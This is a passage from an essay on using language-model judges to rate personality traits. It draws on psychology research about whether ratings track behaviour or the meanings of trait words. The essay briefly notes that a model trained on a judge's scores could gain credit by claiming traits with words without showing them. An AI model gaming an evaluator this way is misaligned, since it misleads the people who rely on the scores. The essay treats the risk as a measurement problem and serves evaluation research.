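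Advice can use many trait words without describing anyone. "Be dependable, because organized people go far" praises conscientiousness but attributes it to neither the writer nor the reader. It suggests that the writer values the trait, but many people who value punctuality still arrive late. Giving advice is itself a behavior, and Buss and Craik's raters considered unsolicited advice a fairly good example of dominance.

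### Should a judge discount trait words?

The argument for giving trait words less weight than behavior runs as follows:

1. A trait is a tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways, so a trait score should depend on evidence of that tendency.
2. Anyone can write "I am organized", including people who are not.
3. Writing an organized plan is harder for someone who is disorganized.
4. Organized behavior is therefore better evidence of being organized than the word is, and a judge should give it more weight.

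A writer's claim to be organized is useful evidence whenever organized people make it clearly more often than others do, and it deserves more weight the larger that difference is. In an invented example, half of all writers are organized, and 60% of the organized ones and 20% of the others would call themselves organized. Then 30% of all writers make the claim truthfully and 10% make it falsely, so a writer who makes it has a 75% chance of being organized, up from 50%.

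People's descriptions of themselves probably match their behavior when they have no reason to pretend, since people often know what they are like. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 79 students how much they did each of 20 things, such as singing or watching television, compared with the average person. The students then wore a small device that recorded short clips of sound over four days. Their ratings correlated with the recorded behavior at 0.26 on average, the same as the pooled ratings of close friends and relatives. The students predicted how much they argued better than the others did (0.28, against −0.05), while the others better predicted how often the students attended class (0.33, against 0.07).

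That result is stronger than it seems, since four days is a short sample. But the students were rating particular behaviors, so the study supports self-reports like "I sing a lot" more directly than ones like "I am cheerful". *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites 2020 work by Dang, King and Inzlicht that found lower correlations, about 0 to 0.20, between self-reports and behavioral measures of the same quality, such as self-control.

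For some traits, self-description may be the best evidence available. *Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) proposes that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism. Much of neuroticism is worry, which a calm, competent email may hide. Others should do better on traits that people strongly approve or disapprove of. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire describes self-ratings of qualities such as intelligence and beauty as having almost no relationship to reality. Some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so subtracting a constant for vanity would not correct the ratings.

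Whether behavior is better evidence also depends on what the judge has to measure. If it is rating how organized the text is, the first moving plan should score low, whatever its writer believes about himself. If it is rating how organized the writer is in general, a sincere "I am organized" summarizes years of experience, while the plan reflects only one morning. A good judge would then lower its estimate because of the plan but still give the claim some weight. A prompt that asks only for "the writer's conscientiousness" doesn't specify which of the two to rate.

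Self-description is poor evidence of a trait when the writer gains by claiming it. If a job depends on being organized, perhaps 90% of organized applicants and 80% of the others will say they are, and the claim raises the chance that an applicant is organized from 50% to only 53%. A model in training is in a similar position if its developer rewards high scores from a judge that gives credit for trait words. Instructions weaken the evidence even more. If every model prompted to be organized writes "I am organized", the claim carries no information about which ones are. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models a persona made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behavior match those reports.

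Instructions also weaken the evidence from behavior, though less than they weaken the evidence from self-description. A model that writes an organized plan on request shows that it can write one, which saying "I am organized" doesn't show. But to have a lasting tendency to be organized, the model would also have to do this without being asked, and a requested plan isn't evidence that it would.

### What counts as behavior in a text

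We observe a chat model mostly through its writing, so the behavior that shows a trait has to be in the text. Some of that behavior consists of choices, such as what to mention first or how bluntly to disagree. A judge prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality* (2026) instructs the judge to consider such features before scoring a reply, including the speaker's goal, attitude to the other person and style of wording.

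An omission can also show a trait, but only if there was an occasion to act. A model that praises a business plan without mentioning the arithmetic error on its first page has shown something about its honesty or its care. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users with assigned behaviors and counted a trial as a success if the user either expressed the behavior or correctly held it back. The simulated users succeeded in 366 of 400 trials.

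How a model handles a request is often the most revealing part of a conversation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) includes questionnaire items about this, such as whether a model addresses a user's misunderstanding or just does what the user asked. The items ask for self-reports, but an observer could answer this one from a transcript. If the right occasion never comes up, an evaluator can create it. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the evaluator talks to the model and sets up a situation where the model has to make a decision. The evaluator must not perform the tested behavior first, so in a test of making peace after a conflict, it may not apologize first. The model can pass only through its own behavior, and generic acknowledgments don't count.

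Models that use tools leave better records, because a claim such as "I ran the tests" can be checked against a log containing the test command and its output. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) split 27,803 records of 80 models at work into steps, each consisting of one model output with its reasoning, message and tool calls. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, picked short quotes from each step and labeled the kind of behavior each quote showed. The researchers then calculated how often each kind occurred, which kinds appeared together and which tended to follow others. They also counted the words in the models' prose by category.

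This is close to the act frequency approach, but with far more acts than any psychologist could observe. Zhao, Gao and colleagues started with 318 features and kept the 79 that were stable across a model's runs on the same task, ranked models similarly on different tasks and differed enough between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six traits, including "planful" and "responsible".

Even here, the trait names are broader than what the measures capture. The "responsible" score is based on word counts, and models score high by writing "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". The "planful" score is based on the labeled steps, but it mainly reflects how often a model states what it will do next. GPT-5.1 scored among the least planful models, though in one example it planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands, which many people would call having a plan.

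## The dispute over word meaning in human personality ratings

A researcher can count how often a model states a plan in its log. People who rate a colleague's personality seldom have such a record, so they rely on memory, often months after the events. In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that ratings made from memory depend more on the meanings of trait words than on what the person did.

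Psychologists call this claim the systematic distortion hypothesis. Suppose a counselor at a summer camp remembers that a boy bragged a lot. Bragging seems similar to being loud, so she rates him as loud too, although she can't recall him shouting. If many raters do this, bragging and loudness will correlate in their ratings even if boys who brag are no louder than other boys. A psychologist who runs a factor analysis on the ratings will then find a factor, name it extraversion, and attribute it to the boys, although it comes from the similar meanings of the words. The Big Five also came from ratings, so the same doubt applies to them.

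In *Personality Traits*, a critique of the hypothesis, Romer and Revelle (1984) report that Shweder compared this mistake to magical medicine, such as treating ringworm with bird droppings because the two resemble each other in some way. He thought the way people judge personality indicated "the absence of a concept of correlation in normal adults". He and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences form traits.

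### Three matrices

Shweder and D'Andrade tested the hypothesis with three matrices that had the same behaviors in their rows and columns. For the behavior matrix, observers watched a group of people and counted how often each person showed each behavior, and the researchers correlated the counts. For the rating matrix, the same observers later rated the same people from memory, and the researchers correlated the ratings. For the word matrix, people rated how similar the behavior descriptions were in meaning. The researchers then correlated the three matrices entry by entry, as Geng and colleagues later did with human and model matrices.

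If the observers remembered accurately, the rating matrix should resemble the behavior matrix. In a 1979 review of seven studies, Shweder and D'Andrade found that the two correlated at only about 0.25 on average. The word matrix correlated at 0.75 with the rating matrix and at 0.26 with the behavior matrix.

Theodore Newcomb had found a similar pattern in 1931 among 30 boys at a summer camp. Loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated with time spent talking at the table at only 0.08 in the observers' counts, but at 0.92 in their later ratings. Romer and Revelle reprint the figures for five of Newcomb's behaviors. Across the ten possible pairs, the average correlation is 0.16 in the counts and 0.76 in the ratings.

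Newcomb was also bothered that his observers agreed almost as well about behaviors that at most one of them had seen, such as how a boy made his bed (0.64), as about behaviors that many of them had seen, such as lying around (0.71). He reasoned that observers were guessing when they rated behaviors they hadn't seen, and that their other ratings might be nearly as bad, since they agreed on those only slightly more. Romer and Revelle reply that guessing is reasonable if people are fairly consistent, because the behavior observers see is then some evidence of the behavior they don't. The ratings also correlated at 0.41 with the observed counts, so they weren't pure invention. But Newcomb had no data on whether the guesses about unseen behaviors were right.

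### How counting can hide a trait

In a 1979 reply to Shweder and D'Andrade, Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne objected that a psychological concept is more complex than a count of behaviors, and that the correlations between counts depend on how the researcher defines the behaviors. A poor match between the behavior and rating matrices could therefore result from problems with the counts. Shweder and D'Andrade answered that this was "true but beside the point". They said they weren't building a personality test, and that without some simple and direct measure nobody could tell whether memory had distorted anything.

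Romer and Revelle's main contribution is to show why the objection matters. In most observation studies, the observer picks the category that best fits an act, scores it 1 and scores every other category 0. Romer and Revelle apply this yes-or-no coding to eight traits that the psychologist Jerry Wiggins arranged in a circle in 1979: dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. In this arrangement, which psychologists call a circumplex, neighboring traits are similar in meaning and traits on opposite sides of the circle are opposites.

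Suppose an observer sees eight acts, each a perfect example of a different trait. Under yes-or-no coding, every trait's column of scores contains a single 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 1/8. For any two traits the 1s fall on different acts, so the products of their scores add up to 0. The correlation is therefore:

*r* = (0 − 8 × (1/8)²) / (1 − 8 × (1/8)²) = (−1/8) / (7/8) = −1/7

This correlation is about −0.14 for every pair, so "dominant" has the same correlation with its neighbor "extraverted" as with its opposite, "submissive". For *n* categories the correlation is −1/(*n* − 1), which approaches zero as the number of categories grows.

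Now suppose the observer scores each act on all eight traits. A dominant act gets 2 for "dominant", 1 for the traits on either side of it, 0 for the next two, −1 for the two after that, and −2 for "submissive". Over the eight acts, the scores for "dominant" are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1. The scores for "arrogant" are the same numbers shifted one place: 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. Each list sums to 0, the squares in each list sum to 12, and the products of their paired scores sum to 8. The correlation is 8/12, or about 0.67, close to the 0.71 in Wiggins's model.

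| Pair of traits | Wiggins's model | Yes-or-no coding | Graded coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant and extraverted | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Dominant and warm | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Dominant and unassuming | −0.71 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Dominant and submissive | −1 | −0.14 | −1 |

The observer saw the same eight acts in both cases. Yes-or-no coding alone can therefore produce a behavior matrix that has nothing in common with the word matrix, even when memory plays no part. Watching longer may not help, because if Rick keeps acting dominantly, his count for "dominant" becomes more reliable but his count for "extraverted" stays at zero.

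Shweder and D'Andrade's own data may have this problem. In their 1980 study, three observers coded videotapes of four members of a family. "Advise" and "suggest" mean nearly the same thing, but the observers' codings of them correlated at 0.00, compared with 0.51 in their later ratings. The observers could use more than one category for an act, but Romer and Revelle suspect that they often used only one, since one word is enough to describe a piece of advice. Correlations over four people are also very crude.

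However, graded coding has word meaning built into it. The observer gives a dominant act 1 point for "extraverted" because the two words overlap in meaning, so the 0.67 doesn't show that dominant people also do separate things that are extraverted. A defender of Shweder and D'Andrade could reply that this was their point. Overlap also seems unable to explain all of Newcomb's results. The boys' ratings for telling of their exploits and for how they spent the quiet hour correlated at 0.97, while the counts correlated at 0.29. Few acts can have been good examples of both, so the raters were probably inferring one from the other.

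### Where word meaning enters

Both sides agree that word meaning affects personality ratings, but they disagree about when. In Romer and Revelle's model, behavior is only physical movement until an observer labels it. To label a smile and a pat on the back as "giving praise", she has to know what praise means, which includes knowing that it is close in meaning to encouragement and far from criticism. Word meaning therefore affects the first label, and the label affects what she remembers. Shweder and D'Andrade add a direct effect of word meaning on memory. On their account, the observer labels the behavior accurately but later fills in what she has forgotten with whatever is similar in meaning.

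Romer and Revelle regard the effect of meaning on the first label as a matter of definition, not an error. If "friendly" and "hostile" are opposites, an observer who uses the words correctly will rarely apply both to the same act. They compare the observer to a scientist who measures the length and width of many rectangles. Length and width are independent concepts, so the scientist would suspect his instruments if the measurements turned out to be strongly related.

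To find out which route matters, Romer and Revelle recruited eight psychology graduate students. Each student read 32 short descriptions of eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". The four descriptions of each man all came from one of Wiggins's eight traits. Four students labeled each description with the one trait that fitted it best. The other four rated each description from 1 to 7 on all eight traits. Afterwards all eight students rated every man on every trait from memory.

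| Matrices compared | Seven earlier studies | One label per description | Ratings on all eight traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate record and later ratings | about 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Immediate record and word meaning | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Later ratings and word meaning | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The students who chose a single label reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had found, though less sharply. The pattern disappeared for those who used ratings throughout. Random error in the immediate records can't explain the difference, because both methods were about equally reliable (0.85 and 0.91). Romer and Revelle also checked whether they needed the direct route from word meaning to memory in their model. If word meaning affects memory only through the first label, the correlation between later ratings and word meaning should equal the product of the other two correlations,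 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65. The observed value was 0.63.

That is a good fit, but one student's results make it hard to rule out the direct route. This student rated all eight traits both times, and the ratings from memory correlated with the immediate ones at only 0.11, so the student had mostly forgotten which man was which. Yet the correlations between traits barely changed, with the student's two matrices agreeing at 0.92. The student may have remembered the eight personalities but attached them to the wrong names, or may have forgotten them and, as Shweder and D'Andrade described, given each name a set of ratings that made sense together, high on "warm" and therefore low on "cold".

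The experiment also included no behavior. "Self-confident" is already a trait word, so someone had interpreted Rick's conduct before the students read about him. Each man was also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Romer and Revelle present the study as a demonstration of what a coding method can do, and it succeeds as one, but it can't show how much of an ordinary personality rating comes from memory of behavior.

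### Tests with recorded discussions

*Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (1987) describes a more realistic test. The researchers videotaped eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five raters watched each discussion and then estimated how often each man had performed each of 16 kinds of act. Four others coded every act as soon as they saw it. Two assigned it to exactly one category, and the other two rated how good an example it was of each of the 16. The correlations between behaviors in the later estimates were substantially closer to those in the example ratings than to those in the single-category codes. Instead of systematic distortion, the paper proposes a "systematic overlap" hypothesis, which holds that one act often belongs to several categories and that people take this into account when they look back.

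*Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* (1987), a German-language paper, also compared the three methods on 48 people in eight videotaped groups, but it ran a factor analysis on each record and compared the factors. In this analysis, the records that assigned each act to exactly one category were the closest to the later estimates. The designs are so similar that the difference in results probably comes from comparing factors instead of correlations. Graded coding therefore doesn't always bring records closer to later estimates, and Romer and Revelle's explanation is less secure for real behavior than for their fictional men.

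The same kind of recording can also test people's general beliefs about which behaviors go together. *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987) reports that these beliefs accurately reflected the correlations in both the immediate records and the later estimates. A rater who filled gaps in her memory with such beliefs would often be right. But when raters estimated how likely someone who does one thing is to do another, they paid too little attention to how common the second behavior was. If nearly everyone in a discussion interrupts, someone who jokes will probably interrupt too, whether or not the two behaviors are related.

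Similarity in meaning can also predict real behavior. In 1986 Seymour Epstein and Laura Teraspulsky showed people 21 pairs of behaviors whose true correlations were known from earlier studies, and asked how well one behavior in each pair predicted the other. People did well, which the researchers attributed to an intuitive grasp of psychological measurement. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, gave the same pairs to 60 students but asked only how similar the two descriptions were in meaning. The table compares the averaged answers from each study with the true correlations.

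| Trait | Estimates of how well one behavior predicts the other | Ratings of similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Friendliness | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Extraversion | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Semin and Krahé conclude that people who seem to understand personality may only be using their knowledge of language. The finding that similar descriptions referred to behaviors that really did go together is more important for the dispute with Shweder and D'Andrade, because it means that agreement between ratings and word meaning does not prove the ratings wrong. However, the figures are based on only seven pairs per trait, and Epstein and Teraspulsky chose the pairs to range from unrelated to strongly related, which tends to produce high correlations.

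### Adjectives and verbs

Gün Semin had already argued that the dispute treated all words as if they worked alike. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, illustrate the difference between words for actions and words for traits with a woman who takes a jar of caviar from a supermarket shelf, puts it in a bag, pockets something else, jokes with the cashier and leaves. Witnesses can agree that she did all of this, but whether she is dishonest is a matter of interpretation, which changes if they learn that she owns the shop. "Honest" and "dishonest" also exclude each other in a way that opposite verbs usually don't, since the same person can agree and disagree, or laugh and cry, within a few minutes.

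Semin and Greenslade expected similarity in meaning to affect ratings with adjectives but not ratings with verbs. They asked 225 students in Mannheim to imagine a typical extravert, a typical introvert or an unspecified person, either in no particular situation or in a pub, in a seminar, at an ice hockey match or at a demonstration. Each of the 15 combinations had 15 students. The students rated how often the person would joke, criticize, smoke, tease, laugh, agree, show off, disagree, dominate and get excited. They also rated how well the adjectives "reserved", "lively", "talkative", "impulsive", "sensitive" and "concerned" applied to the person. Another 30 students rated how similar these verbs and adjectives were in meaning.

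For each combination, Semin and Greenslade compared the correlations between the verbs with the verbs' similarity in meaning, and did the same for the adjectives. The average agreement was 0.24 for the verbs, with a maximum of 0.52, and 0.83 for the adjectives. Squaring the averages gives the share of variation that similarity in meaning accounts for, about 6% for the verbs and 69% for the adjectives.

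The verbs also distinguished better between situations. Students thought an unspecified person would smoke more in a pub than in a seminar, with average ratings of 5.07 and 2.27 out of 7. The adjective ratings, taken together, did not differ significantly between situations. This fits the linguistic category model that Semin and Fiedler published three years later, in which adjectives carry the least information about the occasion. Semin and Greenslade add that most studies supporting systematic distortion had used adjectives, or a mixture of adjectives and verbs. On this view, their results came from the wording of the scales, not from a general failure of human reasoning.

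The choice of words probably contributed to this large contrast. "Reserved" is nearly the opposite of "lively" and "talkative", so a sensible rater will give them opposite scores, while nothing in the list is the opposite of "smoke". The 15 students in each combination also all rated the same imagined person. The correlations therefore reflect differences in how students pictured, for example, an introvert at a hockey match, rather than differences in how real people behave.

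Meaning can still matter when a description mentions behavior. Semin and Krahé's pairs were about behavior, and similarity in meaning predicted people's estimates for them very well. But one pair was "neatness with which the desk is kept" and "thoroughness with which class notes are taken". "Neatness" and "thoroughness" are trait words in noun form, so a rater can compare them without thinking about the behavior.

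### What carries over to language-model judges

Shweder and D'Andrade attributed the distortion partly to overburdened memory. Memory can't explain a language-model judge's errors in the same way, because the judge has the text in its prompt while it produces the score. Word meaning could still affect how the judge classifies an act, but this is an argument by analogy, since none of these experiments involved a language model.

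A judge has to use word meaning to know which acts count as organized, but similarity between words becomes a problem when it replaces evidence from the text. Suppose the prompt asks for scores on ten traits in a single reply, and the model scores "organized" before "dependable". The first score is then part of the text the model uses to compute the second. A high score for "organized" might therefore raise the score for "dependable", even if the text being judged contains no evidence about dependability. The counselor who rated a boy as loud because he bragged did much the same thing, though the counselor was relying on incomplete memory and the model still has the full text.

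The circumplex calculation applies directly to judges, because the arithmetic is the same whoever does the coding. Suppose people tag each of a model's replies with the single trait that fits best, while a judge rates every reply on all the traits. The traits can correlate much more strongly in the judge's scores than in the people's tags, even if the people and the judge have understood every reply perfectly. A researcher who compares the two might conclude that the judge relies on word meaning when only the coding methods differ. To avoid this, the people and the judge should use the same scales.

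If Semin and Greenslade's result carries over to language-model judges, word similarity should have less effect when the question is about acts, such as whether the writer confirmed the booking, than when it is about how organized she is. But a model has learned about verbs and adjectives from text alone, so the difference might be smaller than it is for human raters, or might not exist.

Newcomb's observers agreed about how boys made their beds without having watched them do it. Two judges might likewise agree about whether the writer of a moving plan is honest without either finding evidence of it in the text. The mistake of the student who forgot which man was which is also a reason for caution about trait structure. A judge's scores for "warm" and "cold" could be almost perfect opposites over a thousand texts even if the judge gave the wrong texts high scores for warmth.

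## How the trait is described to the judge

When researchers write a judge's prompt, they decide whether the judge has to rate acts or adjectives, and they often choose adjectives. In many experiments, they have already used the same adjectives to tell another model what kind of text to write.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models more dependable, outgoing or nervous by changing their activations, and used a judge to check that this worked. Their description of high conscientiousness begins "Organized, disciplined, and goal-oriented" and then mentions planning, reliability and attention to detail. From descriptions like this, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions for the writing model, forty questions for it to answer, and a scoring guide for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. One instruction in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it. A trait word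 such as "organized", or a paraphrase of it, can therefore appear in the writing model's instructions, in its answer and in the judge's prompt.

### A high score without the behavior

Suppose a researcher tells a model to be organized and asks it to plan Saturday's move. The model could produce the first of the two moving plans, in which the writer starts by claiming to be "extremely organized". The judge's prompt contains the same word, because the judge has to rate how organized the writer is. The second plan shares no trait word with the prompt, so a judge has to recognize organized behavior to score it highly.

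A language model may well be able to recognize organized behavior, but the word "organized", repeated from the trait description, could still influence its score more, because a passage that calls somebody organized usually goes on to treat him as organized. If so, a plan that uses the word would get a high score even if it contained no organized behavior. Researchers can test this by masking the trait words and checking whether the score falls.

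The match can also come through synonyms. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a food truck owner answering an invitation is supposed to sound overwhelmed. The ordinary model wrote that he was "dealing with a bit of a crunch", while the steered one wrote "I am swamped here". The steered reply sounds more harried, but it also comes closer to naming the intended state.

Questionnaires show the same problem more clearly. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) describes how Serapio-García and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an extroverted person and then gave them standard personality questionnaires. Larger models with more instruction training answered more consistently. But many questionnaire items are trait adjectives with a little context, so a model that has just been told it is organized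 only has to agree that it is. Feng and colleagues tried to avoid this by having GPT-4o turn the items of the Big Five Inventory into situations. The judge then scored the model's responses from 1 to 5.

### Scales with one or two named poles

Geng and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini as their judge. Its prompt contained a situation, Qwen's response and a scale with both ends named. On the scale from cowardly to brave, 0 meant a strongly cowardly response, 50 a response that was clearly neither, and 100 a strongly brave one. They averaged the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

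The score is an average, so it can hide a conflict. If the judge gives 10 and 90 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 50, the same as if it gave 50 a probability of 1. Geng and colleagues kept only responses that scored below 30 or above 70. A text that names one pole but describes behavior typical of the other, like the first moving plan, could easily score in the middle. The filter would then remove the texts that could reveal which kind of evidence affects the judge's score more. Geng and colleagues had a good reason for using it, since they consider such scores unreliable for fine distinctions.

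In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when a model acquires persona vectors, which are directions in its activations for traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They named only one pole of the trait to their judge, which scored a text from 0 if the trait was absent to 100 if it was strongly present.

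Naming both poles makes it harder for a text to score well just by being about the right subject. A story about a soldier under fire is relevant to both "cowardly" and "brave", so the judge has to work out how he behaved. A false claim can still score well, because "I have always been brave" clearly matches one pole.

### Choosing between two trait words

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had the judge choose between two trait words instead of rating a trait on a scale. They trained three small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to have characters such as "loving" or "sarcastic", and wanted to know which traits the training had strengthened. They gave a model two trait words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a message from an ordinary user, and the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, decided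 which trait the model had chosen.

Maiya and colleagues used 25,000 of these decisions to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each of 144 trait words. A trait gains points when the judge picks it over another, and gains more if the other trait had a high rating. Under the usual chess formula, a trait rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their pairings.

The method doesn't rely on self-reports, and telling the model not to announce its choice removes the most obvious way of naming the trait. Trait words can still get into a reply in other forms. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the loving version of Llama wrote "I'd like to gently suggest exploring healthier approaches". "Gentle" is one of the 144 words. The sentence is also gentle in tone, so a judge that picked "gentle" over "blunt" would be right whether it relied on the adverb or the tone.

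The training and the evaluation also overlap. Each character is defined by a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements. The loving one includes "My conversational tone is calm, patient, and supportive", and all three adjectives are among the 144. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the replies used to train the models in their characters, and later judged the models. If it tends to express supportiveness with a stock phrase, the models will learn the phrase, and GLM 4.5 Air will probably recognize it as supportive.

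After the loving training, the three models' trait rankings correlated at 0.87 on average, up from 0.44. The models may have acquired the same character or picked up the same phrases from the same teacher. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models for evaluation may introduce "bias and circularity", and say that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings.

The training data also contain a lot of self-description. For each model and character, Maiya and colleagues generated 10,000 texts in which the model describes its own personality, for example in a long encyclopedia-style biography. Researchers have since adapted the method to the Big Five, using constitutions based on the trait definitions. The resulting models both act out the trait and describe themselves as having it, so a judge's score for their replies could rise for either reason.

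How much this matters depends on the trait. "Concise" and "verbose" are also among the 144 words, and a judge can choose between them from the length of the reply, even when a model promises to be brief and then writes 900 words. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) includes "loquacious", "hyperbolic" and "sarcastic" in a list of 19 general traits, alongside the Big Five. A single reply can fully show sarcasm, but it contains only a small sample of the behavior that would show conscientiousness.

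### Listing the clues first

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) gave their judge, GPT-4o, the trait's name, a definition and descriptions of high and low scorers. The judge had to list clues such as keywords, phrases, context and tone, and then explain its reasoning in at most 130 words, before it chose a score from −2 to 2 or reported that it couldn't tell. It also had to say whether it had relied on explicit signs, implicit signs or intuition.

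A researcher can count how many of the clues in such a list are trait words. The judge lists the clues before it gives a score, so they can influence the score, but the score may also depend on parts of the text that the judge didn't list. Asking for keywords first might also make the judge focus more on them.

Molchanova and colleagues also tried to keep trait names out of the texts. They instructed the writing models not to mention their personality traits, and they masked or removed the passages where Claude 3 Haiku did so anyway. Even so, 16% of the word patterns they analyzed in the generated texts came from the prompts. Direct statements like "I am very conscientious" are easy to find and remove, but a word like "responsibility" in an answer about someone's job is harder to deal with, because it may be borrowed from the prompt or may just be the natural word for the subject.

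### Judges without a trait word in the prompt

A researcher can also score a text without giving the judge a trait word. Courtis and Hu did this by comparing texts with reference texts that strongly express a trait. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, then averaged the reference vectors for each trait. A new text's score was the cosine similarity between its vector and that average. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

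The reference texts can bring the trait words back in. If people who write about being conscientious often mention productivity, a text about productivity will be similar to theirs whatever its author is like. As Courtis and Hu write, "Discussing openness is not the same as demonstrating it." Their results for openness were backwards, since texts from a model steered away from openness were more similar to the references than texts from a model steered toward it. Embeddings can capture a text's topic much better than which pole of the trait it expresses, as Yanitski and Westbury found with questionnaire items.

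Courtis and Hu also used this similarity score to choose how strongly to steer the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They searched for the settings with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for lost general ability. Like training on a judge's scores, such a search can favor talk about a trait.

Their examples suggest that this risk is real. In one post illustrating high conscientiousness, the writer says "I just finished a book on time management" and praises its effect on their productivity, but people who can't manage their time also buy such books. When steered toward conscientiousness, the model wrote about "staring at these spreadsheets" over coffee as a kind of therapy. That text is about work, but it doesn't show whether the writer keeps the spreadsheets in order.

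Courtis and Hu therefore added two chat models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, as judges. Each compared a steered post with an unsteered one and had to pick the post that "demonstrates more" of a trait. But the description of conscientiousness given to the judges listed "work-related experiences" alongside orderliness and planning, so the steered model's spreadsheets fit it even if they are disorganized.

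Another option is to train a classifier on labeled examples. Maiya and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to identify which of their 11 characters had produced a reply. To test whether a character would survive an out-of-character start, they had a Llama without character training write the first reply in a conversation and a character-trained Llama write the second. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.95 on the second reply. It was 0.79 for a Llama that had learned only from the teacher's replies, without the self-descriptions and the conversations with itself. ModernBERT was not given a trait word to match, but it could learn that loving replies contain "gently" more often than others. The scores therefore show that something recognizable survived, but it may have been the character or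 only its typical words.

### Comparing judges with people

Researchers usually answer doubts about a judge by checking its ratings against human ratings. How strongly high agreement supports the judge depends on which texts people rated.

| Study | Texts | Human raters | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues, "evil" | 30 pairs, with one text scored below 20 and the other above 70 by the judge | 2 | 93% and 97% |
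| Feng and colleagues | 200 responses, from 5 questions and 4 steering strengths for each of 10 poles | 3 experts | Average correlation of 0.91 |
| Geng and colleagues | 100 responses from 10 randomly chosen scales | 4 | 73% (people agreed with one another on 76%) |
| Molchanova and colleagues | About 288 texts, balanced across four writing models | 8, with 3 for each text | F1 of 0.63 to 0.87 on whether a text shows signs of the trait |

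The highest percentages come from the easiest test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose pairs of texts in which the judge had already found a large difference, and people only had to say which text expressed the trait more, so guessing would give 50%.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with one person's ratings at only 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. For a random pair of texts, the chance that the judge and the person put them in the same order is

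1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 2/3, or about 67%.

If each pair instead has one text from the judge's top tenth and one from its bottom tenth, the chance rises to about 92%. A judge can therefore exceed 90% agreement on extreme pairs and still be mediocre on ordinary texts. Agreement that high does show that the judge rarely gets the direction badly wrong, which may be enough for finding a persona vector from clear examples.

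Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested the harder task of identifying which of four motives for evil a text expressed. GPT-4.1 and the human annotators agreed perfectly on sadism, but the model found only four of the seven texts that the annotators had marked as evil done for an ideal. These counts are very small, but they suggest that a judge can recognize evil more reliably than its motive.

Feng and colleagues had a better sample, because they didn't select responses by the judge's score. The experts knew neither the judge's scores nor how strongly the researchers had steered the model. The range of steering strengths makes a high correlation easier to reach, since the 20 responses for "outgoing" run from strongly suppressed to strongly exaggerated. But the range can't fully explain the result, because the correlation was still 0.88 for "dependable" and 0.89 for "self-interested", although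 steering had changed the judge's scores for these traits much less on another set of questions.

They also compared GPT-4.1-mini with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each trait and steering strength, the three judges' average scores were within 3.5 points of one another on a 100-point scale. But averages can agree even when judges disagree about individual texts. Models from different companies were also trained on much of the same writing, so they could all give too much weight to trait words.

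Geng and colleagues sampled responses roughly in proportion to the judge's labels, including the unclear ones, and made sure every scale had at least one response that the judge had placed at the wrong pole. Their lower figures are probably more typical of unselected text. People could answer "hard to tell". Of the responses that passed the judge's filter, people placed 79% at the intended pole and 6% at the opposite one, and found 15% unclear. The filter also let through 37% of the responses in which people did not see the intended trait. So a judge can agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another and still make many mistakes, because people often disagree about personality too.

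In Molchanova and colleagues' study, the judge's agreement with human raters varied greatly by trait. Its average distance from the human score was 0.44 points for openness, 1.05 for conscientiousness and 1.77 for neuroticism, on a scale four points wide. People also agreed with one another least about neuroticism. The judge found no clear sign of neuroticism in almost half of the texts that were supposed to express some level of it.

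### When people use the same words

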